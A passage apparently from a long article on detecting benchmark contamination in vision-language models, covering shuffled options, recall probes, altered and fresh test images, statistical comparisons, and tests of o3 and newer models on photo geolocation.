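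To check the method, Song and colleagues trained a VLM on 1,340 test questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Its score rose from 61.4% to about 70%. Shuffling the answer options then lowered it by 2 to 3 points, but didn't lower a clean model's score. So MM-Detect responds to contamination, but about two-thirds of the gain from the leaked questions remained after shuffling. On average, the leak added 9.0 points with the original option order and 5.9 with the shuffled one.

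They then tested twelve VLMs, none newer than 2024, on five benchmarks: ScienceQA, MMStar and three sets of captioned images (COCO, NoCaps and Vintage). They conclude that contamination is widespread, and worse in proprietary models and older benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell 5.3 points on ScienceQA's training questions and 2.4 on its test questions. GPT-4o's score fell 3.7 points on COCO, and Phi-3-vision's fell 5.7 on Vintage.

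Most of the other changes were small, and many are hard to distinguish from noise. Song and colleagues classify even a 0.2-point drop on multiple-choice questions as minor leakage. LLaVA-1.5's score fell by 1.1 points on 2,000 ScienceQA training questions. The paper's figures imply that about 254 answers changed from right to wrong and 232 from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, an imbalance at least that large would occur about a third of the time.

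Claude's drop is too large to be chance, but it could have causes other than contamination. Yi-VL-6B's score on MMStar *rose* 5.2 points after shuffling, which is also too much to be chance, and memorising the original order can't explain a rise. Some models may choose certain option positions more often, regardless of the answer. The method can also miss real exposure. InternVL2's developers list ScienceQA among its training data, yet the model lost only 0.3 points on the training questions. Park and colleagues found that several detection methods of this kind are unreliable, for reasons covered in the next section.

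#### Tracing leaks to text-only training

Song and colleagues also tested whether some leaks came from the text-only training stage. They gave MMStar questions without images to the language models inside several of the VLMs and told them to answer "I don't know" when unsure. They reasoned that any correct answers would then point to leaked text. Accuracy ranged from 3.4% for Yi-6B to 25.6% for LLaMA2-7B, and they concluded that some contamination began before the models had trained on any images.

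This is possible, but the evidence is weak. Even the highest score is close to chance, and a model can ignore the instruction and guess. In a check with 1,000 questions, the instruction made LLaMA2-7B answer "I don't know" 238 times and cut its accuracy from 44.8% to 25.6%, a loss of 192 correct answers. If it had only stopped the model from guessing on those 238 questions, the loss would have been about 60, so it must have changed something else as well. Chen and colleagues measured 23.8% for LLaMA2-7B on MMStar without the instruction.

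Translating the questions is another way to change the text. *Beyond English* (Adapa, 2026) translated ScienceQA into French and found that LLaVA-1.5 did much worse, often missing questions it had got right in English. Adapa attributes this to memorised English patterns, but the model may just be worse at French.

None of these methods suits an open-ended naming test, which has no options to shuffle and the same question for every photo.

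### Giveaways in the file and the test session

A model can also get the answer from something that comes with the picture, or look it up during the test. The score then overstates its ability to recognise the subject, even if its training data was uncontaminated.

| Giveaway | Example | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | GPS coordinates stored in the file | Save only the pixels to a new file and check that no metadata remains |
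| Filename or web address | "fairy-pitta-03.jpg" | Use random numbers, and upload the file instead of linking to it |
| Watermark | The name of a bird-photo site | Crop it out or paint over it |
| Readable text | A street sign or product label | Cover it, and score both versions |
| Text in the prompt | The photo's original caption | Ask the same neutral question every time |
| User information | An IP address or earlier chats | Use a fresh session with no memory or location data |
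| Web or reverse image search | The photo's iNaturalist page | Switch off all tools and check the log |

Metadata is common in web images. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) found GPS tags in about 102,000 images from a public scraped collection. Some people tell the model not to use such information. For example, a geolocation prompt in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* forbids "metadata peeking" and reasoning from the user's IP address. But it is hard to verify that a model has obeyed, and deleting the metadata takes seconds.

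Adding false metadata to a photo can show whether a model relies on metadata. In *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, Willison describes how Sam Patterson, a keen player of a photo-location game, gave OpenAI's o3 photos with fake coordinates. For one photo, o3 identified a mismatch between the coordinates, which pointed to Bangkok, and the scene, which looked Andean. This is reassuring, although a model that rejects false coordinates might still use true ones.

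Covering the readable text in a photo can make a model much worse at locating it. In *AI Knows Where You Are*, researchers hid the key text in 120 photos of Korean shopping and leisure areas. The share that Gemini placed within a kilometre fell from 23.3% to 17.5%, while o3's barely changed, from 16.7% to 15.8%. GPT-4.1 nano's share within 100 kilometres fell from 69.2% to 42.5%. Text in the prompt can help even more. When a caption named the place, the share that Llama 3.2 located within 20 kilometres rose from 28% to 83%.

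Whether readable text in the picture should count depends on the claim being tested. Reading signs is a normal part of working out where a photo was taken. But if the claim is that a model can recognise an obscure camera by its shape, the test isn't valid when the brand name is visible on the front, because the model could read the name instead.

Some giveaways are part of the image and can't be covered. Willison (2025) quotes a competitive player explaining that Street View's image quality differs between countries, and that in Senegal, Montenegro and Albania the software left visible rifts in the sky. The only remedy is to use photos from another source.

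Search is the most serious problem because it can reveal the answer for any published photo, including one uploaded after the model's release. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that reveal the name of the test, pages that give context for the question, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. *GEO-Detective* (2025) found that tools and outside knowledge improved geolocation over the same kinds of model alone. A score with search measures how well the whole system finds answers, which may be useful to know but is a different ability from visual recognition.

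### Asking for details that only the source would supply

A recall probe tests whether a model can supply a detail about a test item that is not in the prompt and that the model could not infer. A correct answer is evidence that the model trained on the item.

The best-known example comes from programming. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined a popular test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. GPT-5 had the correct fix and 15 turns to try different ways of eliciting it. One judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

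All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini recited the exact fix and much of the description when given only a task's ID number. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. The GPT-5.2 example is a little weaker because the prompt included a hint that the software shouldn't query a database when the username is missing, which nearly gave the fix away. But GPT-5.2 also included a check for a missing password, which was in the real fix and not in the hint.

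These results show that the models had trained on some of the material, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI nevertheless stopped reporting results on the test.

The same idea works for photographs, as long as the requested details appear in neither the picture nor the file. For the fairy pitta photo, one could strip the metadata and ask for the photographer's username, the upload date or the exact caption. If the test has numbered items, one could give only the number and ask for the species. One could also supply half of the photo and ask what is in the other half.

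Every answer needs checking for accuracy, because models readily invent details. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to identify the bird in a photo they never attached. It named a red-shouldered hawk and described the rusty bars on its chest. On 200 such questions, the leading models they tested confidently described missing images more than 60% of the time on average.

Correct answers need a comparison too, because some details are easy to guess. Suppose a model gives the right month for 15 of 50 test photos. That is far more than guessing would achieve if the photos were spread evenly over the year, but birdwatchers may photograph a migratory species mostly in a few months. Asking the same question about 50 similar photos uploaded after the model's release provides the comparison. If the model gets 14 of those right, the 15 are no evidence of memorisation. Exact usernames are much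 harder to guess, so even two or three correct ones would be strong evidence unless a few people took most of the photos.

A failed probe is weak evidence that the test is uncontaminated. The model may have learned to link the photo with "fairy pitta" without retaining the username, or its developer may have trained it not to identify people. The model may also have trained on a copy of the photo from a page without the username and date.

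## Altering the test images and testing again

Another check is to change the picture so that a different answer is right, and ask again. If someone edited the fairy pitta photo to show another bird just as clearly, a model that recognises birds should name the new one. A model that had memorised the photo with the bird's name would probably still answer "fairy pitta". The new bird has to be as clear as the original because a harder picture would also lower an uncontaminated model's score.

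### Semantic perturbation

Park and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for multiple-choice tests, which they call multi-modal semantic perturbation:

1. Pick one of the wrong options at random and make it the new correct answer.
2. Give GPT-4o the picture, the question and both answers, and have it write a detailed caption for a picture in which the new answer is right.
3. Have an image generator, Flux, draw that caption. An add-on called ControlNet makes it follow the outlines of the original, so the composition stays about the same.
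4. Throw out any new picture that doesn't give the question one clear answer.
5. Score the model on the remaining items with the original pictures and then with the altered ones. A fall counts as a sign of contamination.

In one item, the speed limit on a road sign changed from 35 to 45 and the rest of the scene stayed much the same.

To test the procedure, they deliberately contaminated two small models, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, by training them on the test questions and answers for one to three passes. They used ordinary fine-tuning for some versions and, for others, LoRA, which trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table gives some of the results for Chen and colleagues' MMStar test.

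| Model | Original images | Altered images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, clean | 37.8% | 69.3% | +31.5 |
| LLaVA, one LoRA pass | 52.5% | 44.2% | −8.3 |
| LLaVA, three LoRA passes | 54.3% | 38.2% | −16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, clean | 62.0% | 78.2% | +16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, one LoRA pass | 78.4% | 71.3% | −7.1 |
| Qwen2-VL, three ordinary passes | 99.0% | 56.0% | −43.0 |

Both clean models did better on the altered images, while every contaminated version did worse. The pattern was the same on RealWorldQA, a test about real-world scenes. The clean LLaVA rose from 52.0% to 56.4%, while the version contaminated through three LoRA passes fell from 79.5% to 44.8%.

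The procedure's main practical advantage is that it doesn't require comparing the model with a version that definitely never trained on the test. Nobody outside OpenAI could obtain such a version of GPT-5.

### How the rival detectors failed

Park and colleagues ran several older methods on the same contaminated models, including Chen and colleagues' leakage measure, which flags a model if its blind score rises after training. On MMStar, it detected five of the six contaminated LLaVA models. It missed the sixth, which had been through three ordinary passes, because that model's blind score fell from 19.4% before the leak to 8.7%.

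CircularEval asks each multiple-choice question several times with the options rotated, and counts it as correct only if the model gets it right every time. The clean LLaVA lost 11.7 points under this rule, while the version with three LoRA passes gained 1.2, so a drop in score can't be the sign of contamination here.

"Choice confusion" makes a test easier by replacing the wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions. A model that had only memorised the items shouldn't benefit. But the contaminated LLaVA models all gained between 1 and 21 points on MMStar, so a rule that flags falling scores missed all six. The clean model gained 34 points, so the method would have looked much better if it had compared the models' gains with those of a clean model.

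Three other methods check how readily a model reproduces the wording of the test. In one, the model has to fill in answer options that the tester has hidden. LLaVA managed this 14.5% of the time before it was trained on the test and 2.9% of the time after three LoRA passes over it, although the rate should have risen if the method worked.

Park and colleagues suggest that changing only the text may not be enough to detect contamination in a VLM, because the model can still rely on the unchanged picture. They also rate MM-Detect as unreliable.

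### Does a fall mean contamination?

The altered images were often easier than the originals. In one, the new road sign was larger and easier to read. Park and colleagues wanted this because a clean model should then do at least as well on the altered images, which makes any fall suspicious. But the rule can also miss contamination when the altered images are easier. The clean LLaVA gained 31.5 points on MMStar, so contamination that cut this gain by 20 points would still leave a gain of 11.5, and the model would pass. On RealWorldQA, the rule could instead flag a clean model. The clean Qwen2-VL gained only 0.9 points there, or four items out of 440, so it would have been flagged as contaminated if it had missed five more by chance.

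Filtering also removed about two-thirds of MMStar. The paper gives the number of surviving items as 478 of 1,500 in one passage and 495 in another, and its percentages fit 495. For RealWorldQA, 440 of 765 items survived. Park and colleagues reply that clean models score about the same on the surviving items as on the full test. On MMStar, Qwen2-VL's two scores are close (61.6% against 59.8%), but LLaVA's are further apart (37.8% against 32.9%). I doubt the filtering caused the drops in score, though, because the scores being compared come from the original and altered versions of the same items.

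They also used OpenAI's o3 to filter the items. It kept 294 RealWorldQA items, including 253 that the human filter had kept. That works out to modest agreement, on 70% of the 765 items. The contaminated models still did worse on the altered images, both with o3's filtering and when a small open model, Molmo, wrote the captions instead of GPT-4o.

A more serious problem is that fine-tuning on a narrow set of questions can damage a model as well as teach it the answers. These experiments compare the fine-tuned model with the untouched one, not with one trained equally long on other questions. In one experiment, after LLaVA trained for a single LoRA pass on a mixture of six tests that included RealWorldQA, its score on the original RealWorldQA items fell from 52.0% to 45.9%. It got 41.6% of the altered items right, against 56.4% for the clean model. The rule correctly flagged the model as having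 trained on the test, even though that training had not inflated its score.

A model's wrong answers can help distinguish the effects of image damage from memorisation. If the model has memorised the old answers, most of its mistakes on the altered images should be the old correct options. With four options, a model that picks its wrong answers at random would choose the old one in only a third of its mistakes.

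How the models became contaminated also matters. A developer is unlikely to train on an obscure bird test three times, and is more likely to include a copy by accident in a much larger dataset. Park and colleagues simulated something like this by mixing RealWorldQA into 665,000 other training examples and training LLaVA on the mixture once. The model got 228 of the 440 original items right, one fewer than the clean model, and 220 of the altered ones.

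They count that fall as a successful detection, but a net change of eight answers is weak evidence. If 100 answers had changed, 54 for the worse and 46 for the better, chance alone would produce an imbalance at least that large about half the time. The finding that one copy gave the model no advantage is perhaps more useful. Real pretraining involves far more data, which would probably dilute a single copy further, although the result could differ for images with many copies.

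The most convincing support comes from real photographs, because flaws in generated images can't explain a difference in scores there. NaturalBench contains pairs of photos of the same scene under different conditions. After training on one photo from each pair, LLaVA scored up to 98.6% on those photos but only 52.7% on their partners. The clean model scored about 66% on both sets.

### When the old answer is general knowledge

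A model can also give the old answer because it knows what the subject normally looks like. Several experiments have altered familiar subjects, and the models often answered as if nothing had changed.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added an extra leg to pictures of 91 animals and asked five models how many legs each animal had. The models were right about 2% of the time. Across seven kinds of subject, including logos, flags and game boards, they averaged 17%, and 76% of their answers were the ones the researchers had expected from a biased model. Every model scored 100% on unaltered pictures.

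Newer models still often give the usual count when a picture has been altered. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of generated images, such as a rabbit with two ears and a rabbit with four. The models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The usual count made up 77% of the models' errors on the altered pictures. Models gave it about two-thirds of the time when a part was missing and 22–36% of the time when there was an extra one. In a separate test, *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 scored 78.3% on original images and 46.7% on altered ones.

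These falls don't show contamination. Alzahrani and colleagues generated both pictures in each pair for the test, so there was no published original for the models to memorise. The models learned that rabbits have two ears from many other pictures and texts, which is concept exposure. Yet Park and colleagues' rule would flag a 42-point fall as a leak. The rule can only work if the altered picture shows something ordinary. A speed limit of 45 is as plausible as one of 35, but a five-legged puma contradicts what the model has learned about pumas.

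Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' image encoders, and it got the leg counts right 95% of the time, so the information had reached the model. Removing the background raised the models' accuracy across all the subjects from 17% to 38%, which suggests that the familiar setting helps trigger the usual answer. Some of the errors have nothing to do with knowledge of the world. The models scored only 22% on grids of dots and tally marks that the researchers invented, each with one odd cell, and often gave the count that the surrounding pattern suggested.

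Optical illusions are harder to classify as contamination. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. The figure is famous, and the models that Vo and colleagues tested could state its name, the usual question and the answer, which is close to having trained on a test item. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) found that many models reported an illusion even in lookalike pictures without one, such as a picture where the two circles really do differ in size.

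Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tried to measure how much of this is memory. They altered 27 classic illusions so that the correct answer reversed, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 4.5%. When they made the same changes to control figures without the parts that create the illusion, its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 52.2%. So about half of the 87-point fall occurred even without a famous figure to remember. The Qwen models' accuracy fell further on the controls than on the illusions, which points to weak vision more than to memory.

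### Editing the photos in a naming test

Semantic perturbation is hard to apply to a test of rare birds. Identifying a bird depends much on its shape, and a generator that follows the original outlines would paint the new species onto the old one's body. The generator may also be unable to depict the new species accurately. *TreeAdapter* (Sun, Duan and Chen, 2026) reports that a general image generator asked for a particular species tends to produce a generic picture of a broader group. The cause is a shortage of training images. In one fish dataset used in the paper, 41% of the species had only one.

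Specialised generators may help, but perhaps not by much. The one in *TaxaAdapter* (2026) did about as well as general generators on 51 bird species that were missing from its training data. Someone who knows the birds would still have to check every picture. Generators can get even well-known subjects wrong. Vo and colleagues asked for an Audi with five rings and often got the usual four.

#### Flips, rotations and crops

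Simple edits avoid this problem because they don't change the correct answer, as when a photo of a fairy pitta is mirrored. The test is whether the edit stops the model from recalling any name it memorized with the original photo.

Lu, Miao and Lam (2024), in *Clean Evaluations on Contaminated Visual Language Models*, collected questions about video-game screenshots and trained two copies of a small VLM called InternVL, one of them on data that included the test questions. The scores below measure, from 0 to 100, how much the words in each model's answers overlap with those in the correct answers.

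| Edit | Clean model | Contaminated model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 78.7 | 16.2 |
| Mirror flip | 51.7 | 59.8 | 8.1 |
| Rotation by 30° | 58.3 | 65.1 | 6.8 |
| Rotation by 180° | 44.6 | 50.9 | 6.3 |
| Red and blue swapped | 57.5 | 70.8 | 13.3 |

The clean model also scored lower after every edit, so the evidence of contamination is how much further the contaminated model's score fell. After the mirror flip, the contaminated model lost 18.8 points and the clean model lost 10.8, a difference of 8 points. Someone testing a commercial model has no clean copy of it, but can make the same edits to similar photos taken after the model's release and compare the drop on those photos with the drop on the test images.

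The contaminated model also stayed ahead after every edit. Lu and colleagues recommend the colour swap because training on colour-swapped images didn't improve their model's score, whereas developers could train on flips and rotations in advance. But the swap left most of the contaminated model's lead in place. It is also a poor choice for birds, because swapping the colours of the fairy pitta's red belly and blue wing patches, for example, would produce a bird that doesn't exist.

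Rotation may be especially hard on unfamiliar subjects. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) asked models whether one picture was a rotated version of another. GPT-5.2 was right 99.5% of the time for photos and about 76% for handwritten characters from 50 scripts, and the models generally did worse on rare scripts than on familiar ones. Naming a rotated bird is a different task, but I expect an uncontaminated model to have more trouble with an upside-down pitta than with an upside-down pigeon.

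Mirror flips and mild crops are therefore the fairest of these edits, at least for animals. A flip reverses the lettering on a camera, and it moves the traffic to the other side of the road in a geolocation photo. But flips and mild crops are also the edits most likely to leave a memorised photo recognisable to the model. In the experiment by Ramos and colleagues, CLIP's encoder was good at matching flipped and cropped copies to their originals, so a model built on a similar encoder may well recognise the edited photo. Blur and noise seem no better. *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models via Cross-modal Semantic Alignment* (2026) describes a way to detect whether a model trained on a given image, and the method still worked after heavy blur or noise. It did much worse only when extreme cropping removed the main subject. Contamination therefore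 remains possible even if a model scores just as well on flipped images.

#### Replacing the bird and keeping the background

A stronger edit replaces the fairy pitta with another bird that the model can identify, such as a kingfisher. If the model still answers "fairy pitta", it must be getting the name from the background.

Cutting and pasting leaves traces that could cause recognition errors, so the edit needs a control. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water, to compare swaps between land and water with swaps to another background of the same type. Changing the type of background shifted three matching models' confidence in their answers. The equivalent control here is to paste a different fairy pitta into the test photo. If the model can't name that bird, the pasting itself is causing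 errors.

The background can also affect a model that has never trained on the photo, because a dark forest floor makes a pitta more likely than a gull. So this edit also needs the comparison with newer photos. If the model gives the old name for 12 of 40 edited test photos and for 11 of 40 edited photos from after its release, habitat is enough to explain the result. If it gives the old name for only 3 of the 40 newer photos, habitat and chance are poor explanations, and the model has probably learned something about the particular test photos or their source.

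#### Using a second photo of the same subject

The simplest alteration is to show the model another photo of the same bird or object. The correct answer stays the same, but having memorized the first photo should be of little help. Someone who owns the object, such as an obscure camera, can take a new photo in a minute.

Wild animals are harder to test this way because the second photo often comes from the same burst as the first. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) paired photos of individual animals from five wildlife catalogues, and the closest match was often a frame taken seconds earlier or later. Such a frame is nearly a duplicate, and the photographer may have uploaded both. A photo from another day is better if it is equally clear. In *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, every model scored 9.6 to 26.6 points lower on pictures from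 automatic wildlife cameras than on iNaturalist photos, so a less clear second photo could lower scores that much even without contamination.

The retest should include every item, not only the ones the model got right. Suppose an uncontaminated model has a 70% chance of naming the bird in any photo. If testers retest only the photos it got right, its score on those photos will drop from 100% to about 70%, which looks just like the effect of memorisation.

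With all the items included, the comparison uses those where the result changed. In a test with 50 pairs of photos, the model might name ten birds correctly only in the original photo and three only in the second one. If the two sets of photos were equally easy for it, a split at least that lopsided in favour of the originals would happen about 5% of the time. With so few photos, that would be little more than a reason to investigate further.

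## Comparing published images with new ones, with photo geolocation as the example

Testing a model on a second photo of the same bird is the simplest case of a more general check, which compares the model's scores on published and fresh images. Fresh images are those that were taken after the developer collected the training data, or that were never published. The model can't have memorised them, so a much lower score on them may be a sign of contamination.

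The fresh images could also just be harder. To allow for that, testers give both sets to a reference, which can be a group of people or an older model. Suppose a model and some birdwatchers name the birds in both sets:

| | Published photos | Fresh photos | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Birdwatchers | 70% | 66% | 4 points |

The birdwatchers also did worse on the fresh photos, so difficulty probably explains about 4 of the model's 10 points. The evidence of contamination is the other 6 points, the difference between the two gaps:

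excess = (model on published − model on fresh) − (reference on published − reference on fresh)

An older model is a cheaper reference than birdwatchers, but it may have trained on the same published photos. That would inflate the gap between its scores on published and new photos, and subtracting that gap would hide the contamination. The safest choice is a model that came out before the published photos went online.

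### Matching the two sets

The published and new images should match on anything that affects difficulty. Bird photos, for example, should show the same species at about the same sharpness and size in the frame. In geolocation (working out where a photo was taken), landmarks strongly affect difficulty. *Not Where You Think* (2026) used CLIP to score how much each photo resembled a landmark, and left the highest-scoring ones out of its test of 525 photos. A tester could use the same method to pair each published photo with a new one that has a similar score.

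A new image can show a scene that also appears in a model's training data. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities* (2025) uses Street View images facing in random directions and argues that a model has almost certainly not trained on exactly the same view. But the model may have trained on another view from the same spot that shows some of the same houses.

Scores can also depend on whether a system's data include other photos by the photographers who took the test photos. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where or Who?*, examined five public geolocation tests. In four of them, 56% to 98% of the test photos came from people whose other photos were in the data that specialised geolocation systems train on or search. One such system, GeoRanker, looks up similar photos in a database. It placed 32.7% of the photos in YFCC4k, a test made of Flickr photos, within a kilometre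 of the right spot. The score fell to 25.1% when the researchers removed from the database any test photos it contained, along with many random ones. When they instead removed every photo by the test photographers, which left a database of the same size, the score fell to 12.1%.

So copies of the test photos raised the score by up to 7.6 points, and other photos by the same people raised it by about 13 more. Both effects are probably much smaller for a VLM, which doesn't search a database of photos. A tester could measure them with two sets of new photos, one by the photographers who took the published photos and one by other people. A lower score on the same photographers' new photos than on their published ones would suggest that the model had memorised the published ones. A further drop on other people's photos would suggest that it had trained on other work by the original photographers.

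### How many photos the comparison needs

The standard error of a score is roughly its typical chance error. If a model gets 60% right on *n* published photos and 50% right on *n* fresh ones, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / *n* + 0.5 × 0.5 / *n*) = 0.7 / √*n*.

With 200 photos on each side, the standard error of the gap is 4.9 points, so the 10-point gap is about two standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 20. With 50 photos on each side, the standard error is 9.9 points, and chance would produce such a gap about a third of the time. Geolocation tests are often small. GeoBench, for example, used about 100 images for most models and as few as 20 for some expensive ones, according to Epoch AI.

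The reference's scores also contain chance error. If its scores were similar to the model's and its mistakes were independent of the model's, the standard error of the difference between their gaps would be 7 points with 200 published and 200 new photos. But the model and the reference are tested on the same photos and tend to miss the same hard ones, so a paired test can reduce the standard error.

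Suppose two models name the birds in the same 200 photos, and one gets 120 right and the other 100. If we treated the two scores as coming from separate samples, the difference would be two standard errors. A paired test uses only the photos that exactly one model got right, because the rest can't show which model is better. If only the first model is right on 30 photos and only the second on 10, the difference is (30 − 10) / √(30 + 10), or 3.2 standard errors.

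Testers can't pair published photos with new ones because they are different pictures, but they can pair the model's result with the reference's on each photo. If one is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the photos, this pairing reduces the standard error of the difference between the model-reference gaps on published and new photos from 7 points to about 4.5.

Jiang and colleagues calculated a difference of this kind for GeoRanker, with the VLM Gemini 3.8 Flash as the reference. On 2,644 photos by people who also had photos in the database, GeoRanker scored 6.4 points higher than Gemini. On 1,425 photos by other people, it scored 9.5 points lower. The difference between these two results was 15.8 points, with a 95% interval of 12.7 to 19.0. Copies of the test photos can't explain it, because the researchers had set aside the photos that had copies.

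On 5,000 street-level photos, Gemini named the right country 66.4% of the time, with a confidence interval of 61.2% to 71.8%. The interval comes from resampling photographers instead of photos, since one person's photos tend to be easy or hard together. If the photos had been independent, the interval would have been only about 1.3 points either way. The 5,000 photos gave about as much precision as 300 independent ones. A test with 200 bird photos from ten birdwatchers would have the same problem.

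### The reports about o3

In April 2025, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave OpenAI's new model o3 a photo of a beach, and it correctly identified Marina State Beach in California. Other people soon got similar results, and heise online's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely* reported that OpenAI had confirmed the ability. Sceptics suspected that o3 was using metadata or earlier chats.

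Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tested o3 on a Street View image and several old photos of his own that had never been online. He pasted screenshots into a new file to remove the metadata and flipped the pictures to make them harder to match with Street View.

| Picture | True location | o3's first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Empty plain (Street View) | Texas–New Mexico border | Right region, but about 110 miles off when asked for a point |
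| Rocks and a home-made flag | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Within 8 km of a point just north-east of Gorak Shep |
| Dorm room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University |
| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
| Close-up of a brown river | Mekong, Thailand | Ganges, India |
| House | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

Since the Nepal photo had never been online, o3 can't have memorised it. One reader objected that anyone might guess Everest for a flag planted among high rocks. Alexander replied, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, that o3's reasoning had focused on the trail to Everest Base Camp, which runs close to where he took the photo, rather than the camp itself. He then tried two other vague mountain photos, and o3 recognised Mount Fuji but not Mount Olympus.

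His readers' results were also mixed. One reader tried ten of their own photos, and o3 placed four within about 3 km and missed the other six by 230 to 10,500 km. The four it placed were mostly of tourist spots. Another reader tried unpublished photos of Siberian streets, and o3 was often thousands of kilometres out. This pattern fits concept exposure, since tourists post many pictures of the same places. Memorising test photos can't explain the hits on unpublished photos.

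Sam Patterson, a highly ranked player of GeoGuessr (a game where players locate Street View scenes), played five rounds against o3. The model named all five countries and twice guessed within a few hundred metres of the right spot, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*. Willison reports that o3 guessed closer in only two rounds but won narrowly on points. After testing o3 for about 20 rounds, Patterson judged it at least as good as players of his rank, though it often took more than four minutes and he usually took less than two.

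Patterson included a human comparison but used only published images. Alexander used mostly new photos but had no human comparison. Neither test could measure how much contamination contributed. Patterson's match may also have been too easy to show a difference between the players, since Alexander found signs with place names in about half of its scenes. o3 also searched the web during some rounds.

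### A test on 200 public photos

For his 2026 blog post *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, Sean Goedecke tested o3 on 200 public photos from Wikimedia Commons, iNaturalist and Geograph, a site with photos of places across Britain and Ireland. He mainly wanted to know whether Piper's long prompt made o3 better at locating photos. It didn't. He also found that two newer OpenAI models did worse than o3.

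| Model and prompt | Median error | Within 25 km | Within 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, short prompt | 83 km | 58 | 109 |
| o3, Piper's prompt | 102 km | 59 | 99 |
| GPT-5.4, short prompt | 163 km | 26 | 74 |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 157 km | 39 | 77 |

o3 placed 19 more photos within 25 km of their true location than GPT-5.5 did, and this lead is probably not luck. It is 2.2 standard errors if we treat the scores as separate samples. A paired test would give between 1.9 and 4.4, depending on how many photos only one of the models placed that closely.

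Readers objected that the photos were public and might have been in the models' training data. Goedecke argued that the models would have done better if the training data had included the photos and their locations. He added that even if it had, the test would still be useful for comparing prompts and models.

#### Would the models have done better?

The median error of 83 km shows that o3 had not memorised precise locations for most of the photos, but a few memorised photos would be easy to miss. Suppose o3 had memorised 20 of the 200 and placed them all within 25 km. It would then have placed 38 of the other 180 (21%) that close, and its median error on those 180 would have been just over 100 km. At a rate of 21%, it would have placed about 42 of 200 unmemorised photos within 25 km, against 39 for GPT-5.5. So 20 memorised photos could explain most of o3's lead at 25 km, but not its lead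 at 100 km, where the same calculation gives o3 about 99 photos, against 77 for GPT-5.5.

A model can also train on a photo without learning where it was taken. An iNaturalist photo might come with only the name of a plant, just as the captions of Country211 photos duplicated in CLIP's training data often left out the location. A caption that did give the location might just say "Cornwall", and a model that remembered it could still be tens of kilometres out. Even if the training data contained the photo and its exact coordinates, the model might retain neither. Goedecke's first reply therefore rules out widespread memorisation of exact locations, but not contamination.

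Jiang and colleagues made a more direct version of his argument using YFCC4k. Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 0.55% of the photos within 10 metres of the recorded spot, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol placed 0.53%. A specialised system that could look up photos in a database placed 14.35% that close, and the database contained about 10% of the test photos. The two VLMs evidently weren't reproducing memorised coordinates. They could still have memorised place names from captions, which this check wouldn't detect.

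#### Is the comparison still useful?

Goedecke's second reply works well for the two prompts, because they ran on the same model with the same training. *GEO-Detective* similarly argues that contamination can't explain why its geolocation agent did better than the underlying model, because it would affect both equally. That is mostly right, although a prompt or a tool could make a model more likely to use something it had memorised. The paper also tests the agent on newer photos from six American cities.

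The reply is weaker for o3 and GPT-5.5, which may have trained on different photos. One could test whether contamination explains o3's lead by running both models on 200 photos uploaded to the same three sites after both models were released. If o3 still led by about the same amount, contamination would be a poor explanation.

Nobody seems to have done exactly that, but the investigative group Bellingcat came close in 2025 when it tested models on its staff's own holiday photos, as GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes. It reused 20 of the 25 photos from an earlier round, dropping five that it had since published. On those 20, GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, a smaller model released alongside o3. The sample is small and the models aren't quite the same as Goedecke's, but the result suggests that OpenAI's models did get worse at this task. *GeoGuessBench*,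 a hobby project that uses Street View, also found a larger average error for the newer model, 945 km for GPT-5.2 compared with 143 km for o3.

### Results for newer models

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested several models on 6,000 public Flickr photos, without tools or metadata.

| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
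|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

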